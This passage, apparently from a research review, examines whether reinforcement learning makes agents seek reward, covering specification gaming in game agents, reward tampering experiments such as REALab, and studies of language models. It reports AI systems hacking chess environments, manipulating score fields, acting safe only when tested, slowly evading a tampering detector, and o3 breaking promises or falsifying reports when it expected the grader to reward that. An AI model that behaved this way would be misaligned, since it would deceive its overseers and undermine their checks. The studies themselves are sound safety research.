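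These results weaken versions of Gwern's argument that rely on what search does in the limit. If 10 million simulations do not remove an error that a human novice could learn to avoid, we can infer little from convergence about the program people actually run. The win rate does fall, as Gwern predicts, but much too slowly for search to be a practical defence.

But the results do not support the idea that KataGo has a goal other than winning. During the cyclic attack, it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An agent that valued large rings of stones for their own sake could build them while correctly predicting that it would lose, but KataGo builds them because it misjudges the position. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are different, because nothing suggested that they had mistaken the end wall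 for the coin.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an agent that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge shapes that it never makes. The network would then lack experience with those shapes but still have the same aim.

### MuZero plans over predicted reward

AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator that its programmers supplied. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the simulator in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses three networks. The first converts observations into an internal state. The second predicts how each action would change that state and what immediate reward it would bring. The third predicts the policy and the future reward. Training adjusts all three together so that their predictions for five imagined steps ahead match the observed rewards, the search's move choices and the later results.

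MuZero chooses among branches with almost the same formula as AlphaZero, but it also passes back predicted rewards. After n imagined steps, the value of a path is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Here rᵢ is the reward MuZero predicts for step i, v is its estimate of the total discounted reward after the last step, and γ is the discount, which is 0.997 in the Atari video games. If MuZero predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0 over three steps and a later value of 200, the path is worth about 208.

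MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without being told the rules, and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. Extra search greatly improved its play in Go but helped only slightly in Atari, where it already performed well with a single simulation per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already absorbed the benefits of search.

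MuZero fits the belief-based definition of reward-seeking better than AlphaZero does, because it explicitly predicts the reward for each action and chooses actions by adding up those predictions. If someone altered the predictions, its behaviour would change. Gwern's claim about convergence needs adjusting for MuZero, which uses its network's prediction even when a simulation reaches the end of a game, where AlphaZero uses the true result. With unlimited search, MuZero would therefore converge on the best plan according to its learned model, including the model's mistakes.

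### Would a planner take a reachable reward channel?

Suppose a MuZero-like agent plays a game in which one unusual action overwrites the score, and its training reward is whatever the score shows. The search has no built-in penalty for that action, so if the learned model predicts a high reward after it, the search will rank it above honest play, even if the agent has no concept of cheating.

The search must first try the overwriting action, which can take many simulations. Suppose that honest play has an average value of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, that untried actions count as 0, and that the network gives the overwriting action a probability of 1%. Under the formula, the search then needs about 2,000 simulations before the exploration term alone exceeds 0.6. At a probability of 0.1%, it needs about 55,000. MuZero used 50 simulations per move in Atari, so it would usually not try the action.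 Training does add random noise to the probabilities at the current position, which would occasionally bring the action into the search. Once a simulation takes the action and the model predicts a reward of 1, the action's average jumps to 1 and most later simulations take it too. Training would then raise the probability that the network gives the action.

To plan to tamper with its reward, an agent also needs a model that includes a way to do so. MuZero learns its model from its own games, so the model is unlikely to predict a reward for an action that MuZero has never taken. In that respect, Turner's argument from limited exploration still applies. AlphaZero is more secure because its simulator doesn't model how the result gets recorded.

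Planning weakens that protection when the model can generalize. Gwern argues that a planner can choose an action based on an outcome it has predicted but never experienced. A model-free agent would first have to stumble on the overwriting action. If a planner's model had learned from another source that scores are stored in files and that programs can edit files, the planner could predict the payoff the first time it encountered such a file.

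## What happens when the score differs from the task or the agent can reach its reward

AlphaZero's reward matched its task, and none of its moves could alter the scoring. Its record therefore can't show how much either condition contributed, or what intense training does without them. Other agents allow a comparison because their developers trained them on scores that differed from the task or gave them a way to alter the scoring. Some of them exploited these flaws with far less training than AlphaZero had.

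### Game agents that exploited their scores

The CoastRunners boat exploited a flaw in the game's scoring by circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. No boat could score as much by finishing the course normally.

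DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy. Under potential-based shaping, a full circle would have earned the boat nothing, but with the game's actual points, it earned more by circling than by racing. In the reward-gap model, every further update favours circling, so harder training on this score only makes the boat better at circling.

A bug can also make the score differ from the task. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes agents trained on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that doesn't need gradients. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the policy network, adds small random changes to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, and has each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the original network's parameters towards a weighted average of the best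 50.

One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. After the equivalent of one hour on 800 processors, three training runs had average scores between 5,850 and 8,000. After the equivalent of five hours, two averaged 5,137 and 16,673, and the third averaged 263,242 because it had found a bug that gave it very high scores. That run's policy could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million.

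Longer training mattered here, since no run had found the bug at the earlier checkpoint, but so did luck. The successful run used only about 4,000 processor-hours, while OpenAI Five's main run used at least that many every three minutes. Whether an agent exploits its score seems to depend much more on how close its ordinary play comes to an exploit than on how long it trains.

The five-in-a-row program in Byrnes's example came from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers. Most students entered conventional search programs in the tournament, but this entry was an evolved neural network. It made distant moves that caused opponents' programs to run out of memory trying to represent the board. Its score exactly matched the goal of winning the tournament, but the class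 had wanted a program that was good at five-in-a-row.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are closer to OpenAI Five, since they also learned by competing against each other in teams. They played in groups of three to six in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that when nothing penalized leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. This kept them from being caught, and the designers later added a penalty for it.

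In Pong, changing only the reward can change the outcome. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained agents on the game's own score, and with one of their two methods, all three runs won every test game by the maximum 21 points. In an earlier experiment that Pan and colleagues cite, the agent's reward came from a network trained to predict human preferences, and the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

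None of these agents needed a concept of reward. In Q*bert, the algorithm uses the score only to choose which copies of the network to keep, and the networks' only input is the game's screen. The search over policies finds the exploit, and the resulting policy only has to carry it out.

Even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can arise this way. In another anecdote, Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they saw them. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, the programs began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. Someone watching only the behaviour might have concluded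 that the programs understood they were being tested.

Højmark and colleagues treat varied and sophisticated hacks as a sign of general reward-seeking. That inference is reasonable when a single model invents many hacks within a few attempts, but it is much less convincing when the hacks were produced by thousands of rounds of selection.

### Stronger agents on flawed rewards

Each of these examples concerns one agent at one or two stages of training. Pan and colleagues studied systematically how the damage from a flawed reward changes as agents become more capable. For each of four simulated tasks, they defined a *true reward* that captured what a designer would want. They then trained agents on a total of nine *proxy rewards* that differed from the true ones. The agents controlled some of the cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari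 game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

Some proxies included the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight. Others replaced the goal with a related measure, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One proxy measured speed on only part of the road. Pan and colleagues then varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and measured each agent's true reward.

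| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as models grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
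| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular model size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*.

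The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the other traffic never had to slow down.

An invented example shows why this scores better on the proxy. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two want to join. If the two merge, all 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second and cover three kilometres in two minutes. If the two stop, the other 18 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 25 to 27 metres per second, but if the stopped cars take ten minutes to arrive, the average journey lengthens from 120 to 150 seconds.

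The same numbers suggest why the drop can be sudden. Suppose a small network blocks the ramp clumsily, so that blocking earns 24 and merging earns 25. Training then settles on merging. As networks get larger and better at blocking, the reward for blocking may rise to 24.5 and then 25.5. Once it passes 25, blocking becomes the best policy under the proxy, and the average journey gets half a minute longer, although the network's skill has changed only slightly. Before the switch, the drop can't be predicted from the true reward. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from trends is not enough to catch reward hacking.

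They also varied three other things that make an agent more capable:

- **Detail of actions.** They rounded the cars' acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations.** They increased the rate of random testing in the epidemic, so the agent had a better picture of infections. The proxy reward stayed similar, and the true reward fell slightly.
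- **Training time.** They trained a Riverraid agent for different numbers of steps on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell as training continued.

The training-time experiment bears most directly on training intensity, but it covers only one game, Riverraid. Larger networks did not lower the true reward under Riverraid's flawed rewards, but longer training did under one of them. A developer who had checked only model size would have considered that reward safe.

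Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. With the penalty for shooting, larger Riverraid networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, and they earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

Whether the blood glucose case is a failure depends on whose goals define the true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more. A patient who could easily afford it might prefer the policy trained on the proxy.

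Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. It was lower for the trained policies but usually still high, and it was negative only for the merging task with speed as the proxy. The pairs that correlated most strongly showed no hacking, but some pairs with clearly positive correlations did. The correlation covers only the situations an agent gets into now, and further training can take it into others.

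OpenAI Five's shaped reward was a proxy in the same sense, but its developers could measure playing strength directly by having the agent play matches, so a sudden drop in winning would have been obvious. Traffic and epidemic planners may rarely be able to observe the true objective. Pan and colleagues tested whether automated detectors could spot problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. The detectors worked well in some cases, but each did poorly in at least one. One detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the epidemic task, below the 50% expected from guessing.

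### Can the agent's actions reach the reward?

In all of these cases, the reward function worked as written, but it rewarded the wrong things. The agents earned reward by changing what happened in the game or simulation. In reward tampering, the agent instead changes the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent could have an incentive to do this.

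A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as points joined by arrows, where the points stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards, and other facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, or that the agent knows something when it decides. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. An agent, however capable, can have an instrumental goal to influence a feature of the world only if that feature lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

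AlphaZero's diagram in chess has two chains:

position → move → next position → … → final position → result

scoring rule → result

AlphaZero's moves affect the result only through the positions that follow. The scoring rule also affects the result, but no move or position affects the rule, so AlphaZero has no reason to try to influence it.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives about the world. A robot might do the latter by covering the camera that its reward function relies on. AlphaZero's program reads the final position directly from its own record of the game, so there is no sensor to tamper with.

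This makes the absence of a path a much stronger safeguard than good behaviour in training. Although more training can make an agent better at using existing paths, it cannot create new ones. But the safeguard protects only against tampering. CoastRunners and Q*bert also had no path from the controls to the program that computed the score, and the agents still scored well by the ordinary route, from action to game state to points.

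The diagram must also be accurate. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. The bug adds an arrow from the player's moves to the scoring program that the game's designers did not intend. It is fairly easy to check that chess has no such arrow. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are far larger programs, and the same claim is true of them only if they contain no such bug, or none the agents could use.

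A path in a diagram also doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the actual effect might be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

They illustrate the danger with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

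The designers want D = 1 and K = −1, but the agent starts with a faulty version that rewards rocks instead. The agent can correct the fault by visiting a square that represents the user. Two other squares switch the signs of D and K whenever the agent steps on them.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. With D = −1 and K = 1, the agent can earn 2 per step by collecting both rocks. If it visits the user, it can earn at most 1, from the diamond. If it switches D to 1 and leaves K at 1, it can earn 3 per step by collecting everything. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes will do this, although the designers would value the result at 1 − 2 = −1.

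One of their remedies is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function instead of its future one. The agent then gains nothing, by its current standard, from changing the function. But an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it would avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change would neither avoid the user nor touch the switches, and would end up gathering diamonds. Tampering is equally possible physically in each design, so the incentive to tamper depends on how the agent uses its reward as well as on what it can reach.

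An agent can also tamper without planning to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty programs. Each program's score measured how close its output came to a target stored in a text file. One of the evolved programs deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave a perfect score to that program and to every other program in the population. The researchers found out only when they inspected the winning programs and saw that they were still broken.

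### Agents that could move their own reward

In most simulated games, the reward goes straight from the program to the learning algorithm, so the agent can't alter it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind platform that removes this protection. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world, and the only record of its reward is the distance between two blocks there. After each step, the program places one of the blocks so that the distance equals the reward. Both the learning algorithm and the agent read this distance. If the agent pushes or carries a block, it changes the number it learns from. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

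Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several kinds of agent on this platform. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded reward ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

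The standard agent learned from the reward recorded by the blocks. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. It tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth an average of 1.0. Another agent learned the same task with its reward delivered securely and collected apples worth an average of 14.8. It disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since this did not increase its reward.

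This is close to a controlled test of whether it matters that an agent can reach its reward channel. The apples had the same value for both agents, and the main difference was how the reward reached the agents. The standard agent had more time to learn to collect apples, since it trained for 24 hours and the secure one for 8. The standard agent's results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, but the 72-point gap in tampering is hard to explain by chance.

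Uesato and colleagues also tried to make tampering unrewarding. They trained a separate network to recognise it, deducted reward when the network's output indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability rose above 50%. The detector caught a previously trained tampering agent in 98% of episodes and never ended an episode of the agent with a secure reward. But when they trained a new agent against the detector, the agent tampered in 84% of episodes and avoided triggering the detector in 46%. It avoided detection by moving each block a little at a time.

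The agent learned this trick later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper, so the detector had delayed tampering without removing the reason for it. If training had stopped before the agent learned the trick, the detector would have appeared to work.

Uesato and colleagues had more success with a change to the learning rule. They first replaced reward with *approval*, a score for how good a proposed action is, given its long-term consequences. The agents learned to maximize approval one step at a time, so they had no reason to set up opportunities for later tampering. They mostly collected apples but picked up a block if they were next to one.

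They then used *decoupled approval*, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and receives approval for the other. If tampering adds the same amount to the score of whatever action the agent asks about, it cannot favour the tampering action.

Suppose the agent picks an apple half the time and moves a block the other half. Picking the apple deserves approval of 1. Moving the block deserves 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. Under the ordinary rule, picking the apple earns 1 and moving the block earns 10, so training favours moving the block. Under the decoupled rule, the extra 10 is added half the time, whichever action the agent asks about. The average score is then 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so training favours the apple.

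| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average value of apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward recorded by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Reward delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, value learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, value learning | 12% | 11.9 |

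The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally. If an agent could raise the score of one particular action, the proof would not hold. The approval in these experiments also came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, and a developer would not have such a network for a new task.

Neither study tested whether the tampering agents were seeking reward in the belief-based sense. The agents could see the number recorded by the blocks, so they had more information about their reward than AlphaZero did. But an agent that had formed a habit of carrying blocks would have behaved the same way. The habit was easy to acquire, because the blocks lay among the apples and an agent could move one by bumping into it. Kumar and colleagues list this as one of the things that make tampering likely, along with actions that each have a large effect.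 Turner's imaginary glitch in StarCraft II required 300 precise steps, whereas on REALab a single clumsy movement was enough for the agent to experience tampering.

### Language models asked to win at board games

A language model that can type commands on a computer can have very large effects with a single action, such as changing a file that records the state of a game. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published a demonstration in which language models had to beat the chess program Stockfish. The models played through a program on a computer they could control, and they sometimes hacked that environment instead of winning at chess. Their commands could affect the program that decided the result, which AlphaZero's actions could not do.

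Gerson and Aditya adapted the demonstration to find out what influences the decision to cheat. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on chess and on tic-tac-toe with a six-by-six board and four in a row needed to win. The opponent was strong enough that the models could not expect to win fairly. The prompt told the model to get the highest score it could, with 10 points for a win and −1 for a draw or a loss. The model could read the program that ran the game, and it had to play a practice game first, which showed it how strong the opponent was.

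The model could also legitimately trade points for a hint that gave the best next move. Gerson and Aditya varied the number of points a hint required and ran each model 20 times at each setting. They recorded whichever came first, a request for a hint or an attempt to cheat.

All three models cheated more as the point penalty for hints increased, and the relationship was roughly linear. When the penalty was 11 points, which made a win with one hint worth no more than a loss, they almost never took a hint. At every penalty in tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least, and the order was the same in chess. Three less capable models (OpenAI's o3-mini and its two open-weight GPT-OSS models) often took the hint even when it lowered their score as much as losing would.

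It is tempting to read the straight line as a sign that the models wanted points. Suppose a model cares only about points, one hint is enough to win, and cheating succeeds with probability q. At a price of c, buying the hint earns 10 − c, and cheating earns 11q − 1 on average. The model should then cheat whenever

q > 1 − c/11

Skipping a hint that deducts 1 point is worthwhile only if q is above about 91%, but 27% is enough when the hint deducts 8 points. If the models' estimates of q were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across runs, the share of runs in which they asked for hints would fall linearly as the deduction grew, which is roughly what happened.

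But a model that cared only about points and was sure its cheating would succeed would never give up points for a hint. The models often did so when a hint took away only a few points. They may have doubted that a hacked win would count, or they may have had some reluctance to cheat that a large enough loss of points overcame. A reluctance that varied evenly in strength would produce the same straight line, so the results cannot distinguish doubt from reluctance.

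Gerson and Aditya make no claim about the models' motives. They list a desire for reward and a desire to complete the user's task as separate possible reasons for cheating, but this setup can't distinguish them because the prompt made the score the task. The points were also not a training reward, since the models did not learn during the test. The experiment does show that the models weighed the score against what the honest route required.

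They also examined which of a model's early actions affected whether it cheated. They replayed a run 20 times from just before a given action and 20 times from just after it, and compared how often the model then cheated. For o3, trying to read the opponent's source code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and gave it no information. In a run where o3 went straight to the practice game instead, the share of replays in which it chose the hint rose from about 50% to about 80%. GPT-5 did not show this effect. They replayed only four runs of o3 and describe their findings as preliminary.

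The earlier Q*bert agents found the bug through many rounds of random variation, and the REALab agents learned to move blocks over millions of steps. The language models instead found a way to cheat while playing, in a setting they had probably never trained in, because they could read the program and understand what it did. Turner's argument from limited exploration is much weaker for an agent that can do this.

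### Training language models on tasks with loopholes

The board-game tests show what models do after training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines what they learn if their training environment contains a loophole. In its experiments, language models trained by reinforcement learning on four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw. Nobody told the models to look for the flaws.

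In one game, models could earn reward by following the rules only in certain contexts, and they learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test. Another used an automatic measure as a proxy for quality, and models learned to copy text that raised their score on it. A third let the model help evaluate its own answers, and models learned to claim too often that they were right. The last exposed the field that held the score, and models learned to manipulate it.

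In the first two cases, the score differs from the task, and the score field is a reward channel the agent can reach. The self-evaluation game falls between these two types, because the model's evaluation of its own answer is part of its output and helps determine its reward.

In some cases, scores on the intended task stayed the same or improved while the exploit became more common, so a developer who watched only those scores could have concluded that training was going well. An observer of the highway agents might have made the same mistake by watching average speed.

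The exploits also spread, to a limited extent, beyond the games in which the models had learned them. A "student" model could pick up an exploit when researchers trained it on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it. The researchers built in the loopholes deliberately, so the results show what can happen in a flawed environment, not how often real training environments have such flaws.

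Some models don't learn to cheat easily even when they have the opportunity. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to produce cheating through reinforcement learning with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and found this harder than it had expected. It suspects that the models it used, from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, tend not to carry over a willingness to cheat from one coding problem to another. When it instead trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour much more readily than the Qwen models did.

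If that suspicion is right, the same loopholes and training can affect models very differently. A model that learns each exploit separately has to come across each one in training, as the Q*bert agent did. But if a model learns a general willingness to cheat, it can cheat on problems where cheating was never rewarded, and more training on flawed tasks would then affect its behavior far beyond those tasks.

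## Whether more reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward

A language model that has learned to work out what its grader will check can apply that habit to any scored task. If training strengthens the habit even when the graders are accurate, game-playing agents are a poor guide to language models. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3's sensitivity to its grader grew over a large training run. But the run changed several things at once, and an attempt to find the same effect in an open model failed.

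### What a thousand tasks have in common

The slow start that protected AlphaZero from reward-seeking may not protect a language model. When reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about exams, unit tests, benchmark scores and the training of other language models, so it can describe what a grader is and guess what one would look for.

The tasks also differ. In chess, all the reinforcement went to habits that help to win. A language model may train on a geometry problem, then a broken program, then a request for a summary, and the skills that solve one are of little use in the next. The common feature of these tasks is that something scores the answer.

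Suppose a model is trained by natural gradient with a step size of 1, and its 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind, with a reward gap of 0.1, gets 10 updates, so its log-odds rise by 1. A habit of working out what the grader checks has a reward gap of only 0.001, but it applies to every task, so its log-odds rise by 10. If all 10,000 updates came from the one game where the trick works, the habit's log-odds would still rise by 10, but the model would be using the trick most of the time within a few hundred updates.

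Turner's remark about broad curricula anticipated this argument, and his qualification to it matters here too. Nearly all of a language model's tasks come with instructions, so training also reinforces a disposition to follow them across nearly all tasks. The variety of tasks can explain why a model would learn one general motive rather than many specialised ones, but not which general motive it would learn. That depends on how often the grader's score fails to match how well the model followed the instructions, and on whether thinking about the grader helps a model finish a task sooner.

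Richard Ngo has objected that reward is not a natural concept. The number that drives an update has no obvious counterpart in the text a model reads, and its source can be unit tests, a human rater or another model, depending on the task. Højmark and colleagues disagree about the grader. They argue that any capable model has strong reason to represent what assigns its reward, as well as who is asking and who trained it, and they expect these representations to sharpen as models improve. They concede that long reinforcement learning might instead reshape a model's concepts until they no longer match ordinary descriptions.

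The objection is stronger against the idea that a model wants the number itself than against reward-seeking in the belief-based sense, which requires only a rough idea of "whatever marks this". An experiment can test whether models have such an idea and act on it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes reveals little about whether it seeks reward, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test. When Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a choice between the coding style the grader preferred and the one users preferred, it treated the contrast as a test and used the users' style.

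They therefore changed what the models remembered, using *synthetic document fine-tuning*. This is further training on invented documents that present a false claim as fact. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a choice of coding style that has no right answer. Højmark and colleagues used three: list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once.
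2. Pick two authorities and give them opposite preferences. The grader might prefer comprehensions while users prefer loops. The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that models should care little about, a fictional European Union law.
3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents for each authority, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos. In one, an invented transcript of a company meeting, management treats double quotation marks as a matter of core values.
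4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare the styles they use.

The documents describe what each authority likes and never show an AI model acting on it, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour.

The experiment includes an opposing authority because of a problem in early trials. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model that learns only what its grader likes may likewise infer that users want the same thing. When the documents state that users want the opposite, the model has to write different code to serve users than to satisfy the grader.

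For a style f, let R be the share of answers that use it. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, other prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the raw gap is 50 points and Δ is about 2.2. If the rates are 99% and 95%, the raw gap is only 4 points, but Δ is about 1.7. The logarithmic scale keeps a strong effect visible when a model nearly always writes one way anyway. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

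To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the result was less clear for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the extra training moved it towards users without fully reversing this. The measure therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at ranking the authorities in absolute terms.

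### The grader's growing pull on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, saved copies of o3 from early to late in a stretch of capability-focused reinforcement learning with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of the six possible pairs of four authorities, three styles and two directions, for a total of 144.

Højmark and colleagues tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Four were ordinary programming exercises or combined programming with a moral dilemma or a broken promise. The other ten placed a small programming job inside a scenario that invited misconduct, such as disabling a monitor or falsifying a compliance report. Only the style of the code counted toward the grade. They included these scenarios because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading.

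On average, the gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and EU law grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. In the statistical model, the probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 for all three pairings. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed small and changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98). So the late checkpoint had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

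The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the broken promise. On the moral dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank, with only a 17% chance that it had grown. In the ten misconduct scenarios, the probability of growth exceeded 95% for 20 of the 30 combinations of a scenario and an authority opposed to the grader. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the effect was weaker on some tasks. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned models rarely recalled the invented documents there.

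Another measure barely changed between the early and late checkpoints. In evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, they wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their answers and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. By this measure, the early checkpoint already sought reward often, which fits the idea that language models start with the concept or acquire it early in training. The contrastive test instead measures how far a belief about the grader outweighs what users or developers want.

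### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing by any means. In the test, a model can finish a programming job only with a particular file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it.

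| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts by a single fine-tuned copy. In a separate check with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, five repeated fine-tuning runs gave rates between 82% and 86%, so chance differences between copies are unlikely to explain a gap of 78 percentage points.

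The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before any fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on the documents in which the grader rewards finishing. Nearly all of the change in its rate came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both sets of documents, probably because both mention honesty so often. More training therefore made o3's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it more dishonest.

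The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both conditions, so the 9% is also not a sign that it valued honesty. In the condition that produced the 9%, the leadership wanted the task finished, so a model that followed its developer would have broken the promise.

The effect also appeared in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour only slightly at the early checkpoint but heavily at the late one.

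In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled from the invented documents that the leadership treats lying as a failure. It then considered admitting that it could not finish, and wrote, "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail; so the grader would mark fail." It made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example for its clarity. The model combined the implanted belief with its own guess about how the tests would work, so the fine-tuning supplies only part of what a model believes about its grader.

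### An odd number or an even one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a smaller experiment from early 2026, reduces the conflict to one choice. The prompt tells the model to produce one kind of number, but a stray field in the same prompt hints that an odd number will earn the reward. The experimenters counted how often the model followed the hint. They had noticed that o3 often recognised alignment tests and misbehaved anyway, so they wanted a task that gave the model no reason to wonder whether the situation was real.

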